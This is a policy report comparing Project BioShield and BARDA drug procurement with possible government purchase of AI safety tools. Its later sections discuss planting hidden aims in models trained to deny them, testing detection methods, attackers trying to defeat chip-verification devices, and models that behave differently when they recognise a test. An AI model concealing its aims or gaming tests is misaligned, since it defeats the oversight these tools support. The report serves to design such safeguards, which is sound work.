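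A fixed price would also be risky for the team. The FDA changed its requirements for VaxGen once during the contract, but new AI models could change the requirements for example B several times a year. By GAO's reasoning, a contract that reimburses the team's costs would be more suitable. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* recommends purchase promises and prizes for late-stage vaccine work, but example B is still at an early stage.

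With a single large prize, the government would not have to set a quantity for a method it needs to buy only once. But a company with a BioShield contract can also look for other customers, while the winner of a prize for a published method would probably earn little beyond the prize. The prize would therefore have to cover the whole cost and risk of the work, including the risk that another team wins.

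The government could instead buy audits, for example 20 a year for three years from each of two firms, at a price set by competitive bids. Auditing firms would then have a reason to hire staff and improve their tools, and the government could order more audits as the methods got better. But it would have to be clear about what it was buying, because a firm paid by the audit can fulfil its contract with the best existing tools, even if those tools miss most hidden aims.

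## Money promised for ten years and what became of it

BioShield contracts can run for ten years, but Congress normally gives agencies money for one year at a time. When it created BioShield, it instead granted ten years of purchase money at once. It later moved about two-fifths of that money to other uses, and since 2014 it has funded the programme year by year.

### How Congress grants money

An agency with an annual appropriation must commit, or "obligate," the money by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September or lose it. That means signing a contract or making some other binding promise to pay. The bills can arrive later, so one year's money can sometimes pay for a three-year project if the agency commits the full cost at the start.

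Congress can also let money "remain available until expended". The agency can then carry over whatever it has not used, though Congress still decides each year how much to add. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) divides BARDA's influenza budget into $280 million with no deadline and $28 million for a single year.

Congress makes an advance appropriation when it grants money now for use in later years. Companies that develop countermeasures prefer this kind of funding. According to the Congressional Research Service, some say it makes managers favour a countermeasure more when comparing it with other possible projects, and some say it makes outside investors easier to persuade.

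These companies have an interest in saying so, but arithmetic supports them. Suppose a company expects to sell a drug to the government in eight years, and the sale depends on Congress funding the programme every year until then. If there is a 90% chance of funding each year, and each decision is independent, the chance that Congress funds the programme in all eight years is about 43%. A signed contract backed by committed money removes most of this risk, but companies often have to start spending long before they get one.

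A company can't necessarily rely on government funding just because the money has no spending deadline. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes removing the two-year limit on funds for a reserve of drug ingredients, which it says would give the agency more flexibility to "modify contracts and reprioritize funding". That flexibility may be good management, but a company holding one of those contracts might prefer the agency to have less of it.

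### Where the $5.593 billion went

Congress first put the BioShield money in a Department of Homeland Security account. In the 2010 spending law, it moved what was left to the Department of Health and Human Services, where the account became known as the Special Reserve Fund.

Congress could still take money out, and it removed $2.291 billion, or 41% of the total. The Congressional Research Service traced where it went:

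| Fiscal year | Amount removed, $ million | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | 25 | Congress cancelled it |
| 2009 | 412 | 275 to BARDA's development work, 137 to pandemic influenza |
| 2010 | 609 | 305 to BARDA's development work, 304 to basic research at NIH |
| 2011–2013 | 1,245 | 415 a year to BARDA, mostly for development |

The health department committed the other $3.3 billion or so to purchases.

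Very little of the money left the field. Purchases and BARDA's development work together account for about 92% of the original sum, and Congress cancelled less than half of one percent. The transfers also paid for the development work that BioShield's original design had left out. The money for that work came from the BioShield account until 2014, when Congress first gave BARDA a direct appropriation for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

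The transfers therefore helped companies that needed support for clinical trials, but companies that had paid for their own trials, expecting $5.6 billion of purchases, had reason to feel misled.

Congress had expected the department to commit about $560 million a year from the account, but the average was $330 million. In 2006 the department also cancelled VaxGen's contract, which freed almost all of the $879 million set aside for the company's anthrax vaccine. By 2009 Congress could fund BARDA from the account's unspent money, which was much easier than finding money elsewhere in the budget.

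The ten-year deadline may have affected purchases too. The department signed contracts for five products in September 2013, the last month before the money expired. Three of them (Neupogen, Leukine and midazolam) had never had a BioShield contract. Those three, and a purchase of raw material for an anthrax treatment, came to about $315 million, nearly as much as the department committed in an average year. Agencies often sign contracts at the end of a fiscal year, so the timing does not prove that officials rushed, but a deadline gives them a reason to buy whatever is ready.

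### The move to yearly funding

In 2013 Congress authorised up to $2.8 billion for BioShield over the next five years, which kept the average at $560 million a year. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. For 2014 it gave the department $255 million, less than half the average, with no deadline for spending it.

Supporters of yearly funding could point out that the Defense Department and NASA use annual appropriations to buy complicated things over many years. They could also argue that BioShield had never used its money as fast as Congress expected, so Congress had little reason to set aside so much in advance.

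The main counterargument is that countermeasures do not become ready at a steady rate, so the department might want to commit hundreds of millions of dollars one year and nothing the next. Letting it carry money over solves part of this problem, but does not help a company predict how much Congress will add in five years.

The Congressional Research Service also warned that a longer advance appropriation might make later transfers more likely. It suggested that Congress could compromise by appropriating money for two or three of the four years remaining under the 2013 law, but Congress continued to appropriate it one year at a time.

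The Senate's defence bill for 2027 includes $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts to buy nine kinds of missile, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. The administration had asked for nearly $69 billion of the bill's total as one-time spending outside the annual process. The committee put that money in the regular annual bill instead, to make funding "stable, sustainable, and predictable". These senators evidently think money in the regular budget is safer than a single large grant.

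They may be right about missiles. But the military has fired Tomahawks for decades and will probably need more, so the manufacturer has good reason to expect another order. A company with a half-finished treatment for Marburg virus has no such history to rely on.

BioShield has done better under yearly funding than the first grant of $255 million suggested it would. It received $820 million in 2023, $825 million in each of the next two years, and slightly more in 2026. Inflation accounts for a good part of the increase over the original $560 million a year, and the programme now pays for more development work, but yearly funding did not leave it severely short of money. A company deciding in 2014, however, had only the first grant to go on.

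### An expired law and a smaller budget request

Congress has not yet renewed the parts of the preparedness law that expired in 2023. U.S. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a renewal bill on 24 November 2026. Trahan says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies, private companies and supply chains.

Funding continued after the lapse. BARDA's main budget line rose from $950 million in 2023 to $1,050 million in 2026, and ASPR lists the legal authorisation of both BARDA and BioShield as "indefinite". Companies have reason to want the law renewed, but a cut in the yearly budget is probably a bigger risk to them than the lapse.

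The President's request for 2027 would cut BARDA's line to $654 million and BioShield's to $725 million. About $106 million of BARDA's reduction is staff costs that would move to another part of the budget. Excluding those costs, BARDA would lose $290 million, or 31%, and BioShield would lose $125 million, or 15%.

ASPR would keep its 2026 target of four newly licensed countermeasures for 2027. This makes some sense because products approved next year depend mostly on money spent in earlier years. For the same reason, a cut could do a lot of damage before anyone saw it in the approval figures.

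The President's budget request is a poor guide to what Congress will provide. For 2026 the President requested $2.8 billion for all of ASPR, and Congress provided $3.7 billion, more than either the House or the Senate had proposed. The administration also requested $725 million for BioShield, but Congress increased the programme's budget instead.

Funding for 2027 may be harder to predict. The House committee approved its health spending bill in June on a party-line vote, which left the bill's prospects in the full House uncertain, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026).

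In the agencies' own plan, published in July 2026, ASPR estimates that BARDA, including BioShield and pandemic influenza, needs $13.7 billion in 2027, $8.5 billion in 2028 and $11 billion in 2029, a total of $33.2 billion. John Knox, the acting head of ASPR, signed both the plan and the President's 2027 request, which is about $1.8 billion for the same programmes, including staff costs. The plan's estimate for that year is more than seven times as much.

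The plan estimates what the agencies would need if they did not have to compete with the rest of the government for money, and Knox explains in the covering letter that it does not replace the President's request. The industry asked for far less. In its *FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, sought $1.4 billion for BARDA's development work, $1 billion for BioShield and $410 million for pandemic influenza, which together are about a fifth of what the plan proposes for the following year.

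The plan also overstates the likely shortfall. It assumes that "flat" funding would give BARDA about $1.8 billion a year, the amount the President proposed for 2026, but Congress provided $2.2 billion. If that continued, BARDA would have $6.6 billion over the three years instead of $5.3 billion. The gap would still be very large, and a company would be unwise to base an investment on the $6.6 billion figure.

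### The mRNA cancellations

In August 2025, BARDA began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine investments worth about $500 million. The health department said it would let some contracts in their final stages finish but would start no new mRNA projects.

Congress gave BARDA as much in 2025 as in 2024 and raised its budget for 2026. The department that ran the programme, not Congress, made the decision, and a ten-year appropriation would not have prevented it. An advance appropriation can reassure a company that the agency will have money, but not that the agency will keep spending it on that company's technology.

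Investors also cannot easily spread the risk of cancellations like these. Someone who backs 22 vaccines expects several to fail in trials and hopes that one or two successes will pay for the rest. That works only if the projects fail for separate reasons. A single decision against mRNA affected all 22, including any that were going well.

This is strong evidence that BARDA's development commitments are weak when political leaders turn against a technology. It is less informative about BioShield's purchase contracts. VaxGen lost its contract because it missed a milestone, not because officials had changed their minds about anthrax vaccines. But the government can also cancel purchase contracts for its own convenience, so political leaders who turn against a technology could end those too.

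### How long an AI fund should last

A ten-year fund for AI safety need not tie the government to obsolete tools. BioShield's original fund did not name particular drugs, and officials could change what they bought as new threats and products appeared. An AI fund could do the same. That flexibility would matter over ten years, since a fund that Congress set up in 2016 would have predated modern large language models.

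The better argument for a short term is that Congress may be tempted to use a large unspent balance for something else. BioShield's large transfers to other uses began in its sixth year. A five-year fund would have ended just before then, although slow spending probably contributed more to the transfers than the fund's end date did.

Many AI projects are shorter than drug projects, so they also need less protection from yearly funding decisions. With the same 90% chance of funding each year, a two-year project has an 81% chance of being funded to the end, compared with 43% for the eight-year drug project. If the government committed both years' money when it signed the contract, the project would not depend on a second vote.

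Yearly appropriations could therefore be enough for Example B, the method that shows whether a model has hidden aims, if the agency were allowed to carry over unspent money. Its developers would need a contract guaranteeing two years of work and would gain little from a promise about the government's budget in 2034.

The case for advance funding is stronger for Example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running. After IFP's proposed three-year research programme, a company would still have to turn the prototype into a product. Few investors would pay for that work in the hope that a future Congress would create a purchase fund. If Congress provided the money at the start and made it available for five years, officials could wait for the prototype and still have a year or two to sign a purchase contract. Delivery and payment could come after the five years ended.

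Congress already makes some money available for a fixed period of more than one year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026), a draft bill for 2027, would keep $102 million of the International Trade Administration's $590 million available until September 2028. Like CAISI, that agency is part of the Commerce Department. Two years would suit contracts for example B, but the money would expire before IFP's hardware programme produced its prototype.

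AI safety tools may also need funding in advance for a political reason. Companies lobby for BARDA's budget every year. The makers of auditing tools are few and small, and the AI companies they would audit are among the richest in the world. If those companies disliked the programme, each yearly budget would give them a new chance to weaken it. A later Congress could still take back a five-year grant, but the companies would have to persuade it to act, rather than just to do nothing.

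The democratic objection to this is that voters may elect a government that thinks the programme is a waste of money, and that government ought to be able to end it. Five years is a reasonable compromise because it covers at least two congressional elections and one presidential election, and then requires a fresh decision.

### Rules for cancelling and redirecting

Officials have a reason to sign contracts early, because money is safest from being taken away once it is under contract. But signing early was the mistake with VaxGen. An AI fund could reduce this pressure by committing money in smaller amounts from the start, mostly to development, so that it never held several years of unspent purchase money.

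When ASPR named the first winners of BARDA's antiviral prize, it also raised the total from $100 million to $150 million. About half of the $150 million will be left after the next stage, so competitors can see that there is money for later stages, while BARDA does not have to decide yet who will receive it.

The mRNA cancellations suggest that a company with a signed contract needs protection from the agency as well as from Congress. An AI contract could add a cancellation fee to the usual payment for completed work. Suppose a company had completed $15 million of a $40 million project when a new administration cancelled it. With a fee of 20% on the unfinished part, the company would receive another $5 million. The fee would not replace the expected profit, but it could let the company keep its engineers while it looked for another customer.

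The fee should not apply when a tool has failed its tests or a new generation of AI models has made it useless. Otherwise the government would have to pay extra to abandon tools that did not work. With this exception, officials would be tempted to describe political cancellations as technical ones, so a panel from outside the agency should have to agree that the reason was technical before the company lost its fee.

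A fee would help little if one decision ended every project in the field, because there might be no other customer left. The fund could let late-stage projects finish, as the department did with its late-stage mRNA contracts. If it did this for projects within, say, six months of a final test, the government would at least learn whether those tools worked.

Officials would also need some freedom to move uncommitted money. Under the 2013 law, the Health Secretary could transfer up to $1.4 billion, half of the authorised total, from BioShield purchases to BARDA's development work over five years, after notifying Congress. The limit applied to the whole period, so the Secretary could have moved all of the $255 million that Congress provided for 2014, and a company hoping to sell a finished product that year could not have counted on any of it.

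For AI, a yearly limit on transfers would be better. Each year, the agency might be free to move up to a quarter of its uncommitted purchase money into development, or up to a quarter of its uncommitted development money into purchases. That would let it respond if example A's prototype failed or example B suddenly became reliable. Larger transfers, and any transfer to work other than AI safety, would need a vote in Congress.

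Congress already has some ways to track such changes. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, written for the 2027 health spending bill, directs agencies to justify proposed transfers in detail and to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law. An AI fund could publish its version of that plan, showing how much money it had committed and how much it could still move. Companies could then judge how much of the fund was likely to remain when they had something to sell.

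## Who decides that a product works

BARDA can pay a company to develop a drug, and Project BioShield can buy it, but the FDA, a separate agency within the same health department, decides whether the drug works. AI safety tools have no equivalent of the FDA, so a programme that bought them would need its own way of finding out whether they worked.

### Ordinary approval

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company must provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as well-controlled studies by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims.

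FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which is draft advice to companies, explains that the studies must separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as natural recovery or biased observation. A typical trial therefore compares people who take the drug with similar people who don't, assigns them to the groups at random, and hides the assignments from patients and doctors. Where possible, it measures how patients feel, function or survive. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and a riskier drug may need stronger evidence of benefit.

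The FDA used to expect two such trials by default. Its June 2026 draft guidance shifts the focus to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The confirmatory evidence might come from trials of the same drug in a related disease, or from trials of similar drugs that the FDA has already approved.

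The draft warns that a single trial can mislead if the drug was unlikely to work. Under the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. Suppose a drug that works has a 90% chance. If half the drugs in trials work, about 3% of those that pass will be useless. If only one in 20 works, about 35% of those that pass will be useless, even though the trial is the same. A buyer of AI safety tools would have the same problem if most of the tools were unproven ideas.

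### Approval on animal evidence

Nobody can run an ordinary trial of an anthrax treatment. Infecting volunteers would be unethical, and attacks are too rare to supply enough patients.

For a long time the FDA had no answer to this. In the 1980s the US Army got promising results in animals with pyridostigmine, a drug that might protect soldiers from the nerve agent soman. The FDA told the Army in 1988 that it could not approve the drug based on those results. Soldiers still took it as an experimental drug in the 1991 Gulf War, after the FDA waived the usual requirement for their informed consent.

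*FDA Experience with Medical Countermeasures under the Animal Rule* (Aebersold, 2011) describes the argument that followed inside the agency. The Army wanted approval based on a blood measurement that predicted survival in animals. Paul Leber, who directed the division responsible for such drugs, replied that no reasonable person could rely on the measurement until someone had shown that it predicted benefit in humans. Robert Temple, another senior official, thought that animal and human data together might sometimes be enough, but agreed that the Army had not yet made its case.

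In May 2002 the FDA issued regulations that came closer to Temple's view. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* explains that the Animal Rule covers only products against serious harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents. It applies only if human trials of effectiveness would be unethical, field studies have not been feasible, and no other route to approval is open. The company must still test the product's safety in people. The animal studies can then stand in for human trials if they meet four conditions:

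- Scientists understand reasonably well how the agent causes harm and how the product prevents it.
- The product works in more than one species that should respond as humans do, unless one species is an especially well-understood model.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
- Data from animals and humans allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

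After approval, the company must study the product in real patients if an attack or accident ever makes that feasible and ethical. It must also tell patients that the evidence of effectiveness came from animals.

The FDA approved only two drugs under the rule in its first nine years, and both were already on sale for other uses. Aebersold, who used to work at the FDA, thinks the rule's requirements are inherently difficult and doubts that the agency was to blame for the delay. The FDA now lists 19 approvals, including Anthim. The list also includes Neupogen and Leukine, which BioShield bought before the FDA approved them for radiation sickness in 2015 and 2018.

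### Emergency use

The FDA can also issue an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily allows people to use an unapproved product, or an approved product for a new purpose. The Health Secretary must first declare that circumstances justify it. The declaration can rest on an actual or potential emergency identified by the Homeland Security, Defense or Health Secretary, or on a material threat determination.

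FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) lists four conclusions the agency must then reach: that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, that the product "may be effective" against it, that the product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than approval does.

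BioShield can therefore stockpile an unapproved drug and have a realistic plan for using it. According to the Congressional Research Service, since 2013 the threat finding behind a BioShield purchase has also been enough to support an authorisation, even if nobody has declared an emergency.

### How the government bought raxibacumab

The anthrax antibody raxibacumab shows how these rules work together. Human Genome Sciences, a Maryland company, began developing it soon after the 2001 anthrax letters. By 2005 the company had completed several animal studies and an early safety trial in people, according to BioWorld.

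The health department used its own tests as well as the company's results to decide whether to buy the drug. Technology Networks' *Human Genome Sciences Awarded Two-Phase Contract to Supply ABthrax* describes the contract. In the first stage, worth $1.8 million, the company supplied ten grams of the drug for the department to test against other products, in the laboratory and in animals. The department could then order up to 100,000 doses within a year. In June 2006, after the tests, it announced an order for 20,000 doses for $165 million (HHS, 2006), so the first stage cost about 1% as much as the order.

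Only a small part of the payment depended on FDA approval. When deliveries began in February 2009, Human Genome Sciences (2009) expected them to bring in at least $150 million, which suggests that no more than about $15 million depended on the FDA's decision. In July the government ordered another 45,000 doses for about $151 million, according to BioCentury's *Human Genome Sciences, U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2009). That brought its total to 65,000 doses of an unapproved drug, more than half of what it would order by 2014.

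By then the evidence was stronger than in 2006. In the main monkey study, 64% of the animals given the higher dose survived, and in the main rabbit study 44% did. None of the untreated animals in either study survived.

In October 2009 the FDA's outside advisers supported the drug's overall effectiveness but recommended more studies, and the agency then asked the company for more information instead of approving the drug. BioCentury's *Raxibacumab regulatory update* reports that the company complained that the request seemed inconsistent with the Animal Rule. The FDA's decision to hold off is good evidence that it was independent of the buyer, since the FDA's parent department had already committed more than $300 million to the drug.

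It was unclear whether raxibacumab added anything to antibiotics, which doctors would give to anthrax patients anyway. Tsai and Morris (2015) explain in *Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* that nearly all the rabbits and monkeys that got antibiotics early survived, so a second drug had almost no room to improve the result. Researchers therefore waited until 84 hours after exposure, when more than half of the rabbits had died, and randomly assigned the survivors to receive an antibiotic alone or with raxibacumab. Of those given both drugs, 32 of 39 lived (82%), compared with 24 of 37 (65%) given only the antibiotic.

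If raxibacumab added nothing, a difference that large had about a 7% chance of arising by luck, above the usual 5% cutoff. The FDA's advisers still voted overwhelmingly that the combination would help patients, and the agency approved the drug in December 2012. The company had also tested the drug's safety in more than 300 healthy adults. Tsai, who worked at BARDA, and Morris estimate that the extra animal studies, including some on brain lesions in treated animals that died, added two years and over $10 million.

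In its approval letter, the FDA also required a field study of people who receive the drug for anthrax. The manufacturer has written a plan for that study, which will begin when the government releases the drug in an emergency.

BioShield took similar risks on other products. The Congressional Research Service lists five, including raxibacumab, that had no FDA approval of any kind when the department acquired them. The FDA later approved at least four. With VaxGen's vaccine, which the department ordered but never received, the total is at least four successes out of six. This is a good record for unfinished products, but the sample is small and most of the approvals rest on animal evidence.

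### Who could judge an AI safety tool

No regulator certifies that an AI safety tool works. A June 2026 proposal from OpenAI would come fairly close. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable AI models before release, including how well their safeguards work, but CAISI could not block a release.

That month the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a detailed critique of the proposal. Khan argues that the proposal's most important requirements rely on methods and institutions "that do not yet exist". There is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping human control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and few people are qualified to audit the leading companies. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies whose models it would measure. Khan accepts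 that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but wants it to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say.

Khan writes about testing AI models, and safety tools are sometimes easier to test. Officials can test a device that monitors chips without knowing how dangerous any model is. But to test a method for finding hidden aims in models, they need to know which models have them, so the gap Khan describes matters a great deal for example B.

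CAISI is the obvious candidate to test tools, but if it also funded their development, it would be judging its own investments. The Commerce Department could put the testers in a separate office, much as the health department separates the FDA from BARDA. Khan points out that there are only about five leading AI developers, so the government could assess them itself instead of certifying private auditors, whom the companies would pay. The same reasoning applies to tools, because a new programme might have only a few to test each year.

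Testers would be hard to hire because, as Khan notes, few people outside the leading AI companies have the necessary experience. Khan adds that a government evaluator would need rules to stop former employees from judging their old employers. Some AI companies may not want a tool like example A, so the rules for testing it would have to cover bias against the tool as well as bias in its favour.

### What an acceptance test needs

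Without an equivalent of FDA approval, a purchase contract would need an acceptance test, an agreed check that a delivered product must pass before the buyer pays.

Before signing a contract, the buyer and seller should first agree on a written specification of what the tool must detect, on which chips or models, and how many misses and false alarms the buyer will tolerate. VaxGen signed its contract seven months before the FDA published draft guidance on the evidence the agency would want.

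An independent tester should run the test, which rules out the developer, the officials who funded the tool, and any AI company that the tool will check. The developer should know what kinds of cases to expect but not the particular ones, or it could build a tool that recognises only those. The tester should repeat the test on newer models, because a pass is evidence only about the models in the test. Drug regulators rarely have this problem, because human biology changes little from one year to the next.

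### A test for example A

IFP's proposal does not include an acceptance test for example A, the device that verifies what a data centre's chips are running. The test below uses invented figures to show what one might look like. "Forbidden" jobs are those the contract says the device must catch, such as training a model above a certain size.

| What the tester does | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
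| Runs 59 forbidden jobs, disguised as ordinary work | The device exposes all 59 |
| Runs 299 permitted jobs | The device raises no false alarms |
| Pays two teams of attackers $2 million each to spend three months trying to defeat the device | Neither team hides a job or opens the device undetected |
| Runs the same work with and without the device for a month | The device slows the chips by less than 2% |
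| Repeats everything on the next generation of chips | The results are the same |

The test uses 59 forbidden jobs because a device that missed 5% of such jobs would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59 (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). It uses 299 permitted jobs because a device that raised a false alarm on 1% of them would have less than a 5% chance of raising none in the test. Showing that the device missed fewer than 1% of forbidden jobs would also take 299 forbidden jobs, so the buyer has to decide how much certainty is worth paying for.

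This test would be expensive but fairly convincing, because the tester runs the forbidden jobs and so knows the right answer every time. The attack is the weakest part, because the calculation assumes that future jobs will resemble those in the test. A clever attacker looks for a trick that nobody tried, and that trick may work every time. If both teams fail, the buyer learns that the device can resist skilled people with $2 million, but a foreign government could spend far more.

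### A test for example B

For example B, the method that shows whether a model has hidden aims, a tester could start from the design of *AuditBench*. An independent team would train 60 copies of a current leading model to pursue various hidden aims and deny having them, and would give another 60 copies similar training without a hidden aim. Auditors using the method would then examine all 120 without knowing which were which. For the method to pass, the auditors might have to identify the aim in at least 90% of the first group and raise false alarms on no more than 5% of the second.

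The best tool in *AuditBench*, with its 58% success rate, would fail. But even a method that passed might not be worth much.

The score would depend on how the team trained the models. The best tool in *AuditBench* did better with aims learned from documents than with aims learned from conversations. Suppose a method found 90% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. It would score 76% if four-fifths of the test models had learned from documents, but 34% if only one-fifth had. Nobody knows which mix better represents the hidden aims that a real model might develop, so the choice would be partly arbitrary.

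The team would know the right answers only because it had planted the aims. A method might detect side effects of the planting, such as odd phrases left over from the extra training, and miss an aim that a model acquired by accident during its normal training. Testers can't check for this without a good supply of models known to have developed hidden aims on their own.

False alarms would also be a problem. If one in 100 real models had a hidden aim, a method that just met the pass mark would raise about five false alarms for every hidden aim it found. That rate might be acceptable if investigators could quickly rule out the false alarms, but to do so they would have to show that a model has no hidden aim, which is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

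The test could still show that the method usually finds certain kinds of planted aims in a particular model, which would be useful to know. A contract could pay for that evidence, but it should not describe it as proof that a model is safe.

### How a tool could pass without working

A developer who gets paid for passing a test will work on passing it. Even an honest team that keeps whatever changes raise its score may end up with a tool that suits the tester's habits, for example if the tester always plants aims with the same software. Hidden test cases help only if the tester also varies how it makes them.

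A useless tool is more likely to pass by luck if its developer can keep trying. If the tool has a 2.5% chance of passing each time, and the tester always uses fresh cases, a developer who can try 20 times has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The contract should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark after each failure.

AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a tool that passes may not work as well in ordinary use.

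### Does the comparison with animal evidence help?

Someone selling example B could fairly reply that the government ordered $165 million of raxibacumab because the drug saved rabbits and monkeys, and that indirect evidence from planted aims should count for no less.

Much of this is right. A rule requiring direct proof would have kept raxibacumab unapproved, perhaps forever, and would also block any tool against a disaster that has not happened yet. Tests with planted aims also have some of the strengths of a good animal study, because the testers create the condition themselves, know which subjects have it, and compare them with others that don't.

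But the Animal Rule accepts animal evidence only under certain conditions, and example B would meet only some of them. Testing on models from several companies would be a reasonable substitute for testing in several species. Finding the hidden aim is also clearly related to what the buyer wants.

The other two conditions are much harder to meet. Scientists knew which protein anthrax toxin needs to enter cells, and had shown in the laboratory that raxibacumab blocks it. Nobody has a comparably detailed account of how a hidden aim arises in an AI model, or of why a given method should expose it. Researchers could also measure raxibacumab in the blood of monkeys and people, and choose a human dose that gave at least the same exposure as in the monkeys. Researchers have no such measurement to predict whether a method that works on one model will work on a larger one. Leber's objection to the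 Army's evidence, that somebody must first show that the measurement predicts the real outcome, is therefore stronger against example B than against raxibacumab.

Anthrax bacteria also don't behave better because they are in a trial, whereas a capable model might.

The comparison is hardly necessary for Example A, because its test would run real workloads on real chips. The government could reasonably make most of the payment depend on that test.

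For example B, the emergency standard of "may be effective" is a better guide than approval. The government could pay a modest amount for a method that passed the planted test and use the method alongside other checks, as doctors would use raxibacumab with antibiotics. Further payments could depend on fresh tests with newer models and new ways of planting aims. They should not depend on finding a real hidden aim, because a company can't plan around an event that may never happen. But the contract could include a follow-up study modeled on the raxibacumab field study. If anyone found a real case, the AI company would keep a copy of the model, and independent testers would check whether the method could have found the aim.

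## Storing, renewing and using what was bought

After the government buys a countermeasure, someone has to store it, replace it when it expires, and get it to people in an emergency. The government has been better at buying products through BioShield than at these later jobs. A buyer of AI safety tools would have similar work to do after the purchase.

### What BioShield has bought

By early 2014 the health department had committed $3.309 billion under contracts for twelve products, including VaxGen's cancelled vaccine. Figures from the Congressional Research Service show where the money went:

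| Threat | Products | Committed, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | Two vaccines (one cancelled) and two antibody treatments | 1,456 |
| Smallpox | A vaccine and an antiviral drug | 1,085 |
| Botulinum toxins | An antitoxin | 476 |
| Radiation | Two drugs that restore blood cells and two against radioactive contamination | 234 |
| Nerve agents | A drug for seizures | 58 |

About 91% of the money went to the first three threats. The most spent on any one product was $700 million, for the anthrax vaccine that the FDA had already licensed. That spending, about a fifth of the total, provides little evidence about whether a guaranteed purchase leads companies to develop something new.

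Later counts are inconsistent. ASPR's budget justification for 2027 reports that BioShield has supported 39 products since 2007. Its text lists 27 products as delivered to the stockpile or held by manufacturers, while a performance table in the same document lists 34. ASPR's website has lower figures, with 29 supported and 23 added to the stockpile. ASPR may be counting new versions of a product separately in some places, but it doesn't explain the difference. ASPR had aimed to reach 43 supported products by 2025. The budget justification also counts 109 FDA approvals up to January 2026, but these cover all of BARDA's work, including pandemic influenza, and not just BioShield.

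Five of the newest approvals are for two antibiotics, a burn treatment for children, a dressing for radiation injuries to the skin, and a freeze-dried smallpox vaccine. All five also have uses in routine care. Where it can, ASPR now prefers to fund new uses of products already on the market, partly because their continued production depends less on the government.

### Who pays when the stock expires

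The stockpile held $11.9 billion of supplies in fiscal year 2025, and its budget for 2026 was $1 billion. Even if ASPR spent a budget that size on replacements every year, it would need about twelve years to replace everything once, and many medicines expire much sooner. For 2027 it plans to replace "the highest priority expiring products", which suggests it will let some others expire.

BioShield usually pays for the first purchase, and the stockpile's yearly budget pays for replacements, although BioShield has also replaced expiring anthrax and smallpox products. Each product that BioShield successfully adds to the stockpile therefore tends to add a recurring cost to the stockpile's budget. A 2010 internal review found that officials had given too little weight to these costs when they chose what to buy. Since 2013, the law has required the agencies to include these costs in their five-year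 budget plan.

Keeping products for longer can save money. Under the Shelf Life Extension Program, the FDA tests stored drugs and can approve a later expiry date. The programme excludes biological products such as vaccines and antitoxins, which include many of BioShield's most expensive purchases, but the FDA can extend their dates separately. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FDA extended the dates of four lots of smallpox vaccine by 22 months in October 2024.

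The government can also pay a manufacturer to hold the stock. The manufacturer sells the older packs to its ordinary customers and replaces them with new ones, so the government has a right to a certain quantity rather than owning particular packs that will expire. BioShield's contracts for Neupogen and Leukine work this way. An anthrax antitoxin has no ordinary customers, so its manufacturer could not sell off older stock in the same way.

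In August 2026 BioShield bought $36.9 million of cefiderocol, an antibiotic from the Japanese company Shionogi, according to CIDRAP's *BARDA places first order for cefiderocol for resistant infections, biothreats*. The purchase was the first option under an April contract worth up to $482 million. The contract also includes plans for a US manufacturing site and studies of whether the drug works against plague and melioidosis. Neither disease had a BioShield product in 2014. Hospitals already use cefiderocol against infections that resist other antibiotics, so Shionogi could in principle rotate a reserve through its normal sales.

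### A smallpox vaccine and the mpox outbreak

The 2022 outbreak of mpox (then called monkeypox), a disease related to smallpox, was a rare test of whether a BioShield product was ready when people needed it. The product was Bavarian Nordic's smallpox vaccine, now sold as Jynneos, which the health department ordered in 2007 for people who could not safely take the older vaccines. Bavarian Nordic has supplied it since 2010, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US exercises $144M option for freeze-dried mpox vaccine supply*. When mpox began to spread in the United States in May 2022, the FDA had already licensed Jynneos against both diseases.

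When the outbreak began, the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people, according to a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a New York Times investigation. The summary reports that about 28 million doses had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, though the newspaper's headline put the number at 20 million. Officials had repeatedly chosen not to replace them and instead put the money into a longer-lasting freeze-dried version, which the FDA did not approve until March 2025.

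The cost of replacing doses makes that choice easier to defend. By 2014 the department had committed an average of $27 a dose, so replacing 28 million doses every three years would have cost about $250 million a year, or a quarter of the stockpile's 2026 budget. But replacing one million doses every three years would have cost only about $9 million a year and protected half a million people at the start of the outbreak. KFF Health News reported that three former senior officials and one serving official had told Politico the government had known for years that it had too few doses.

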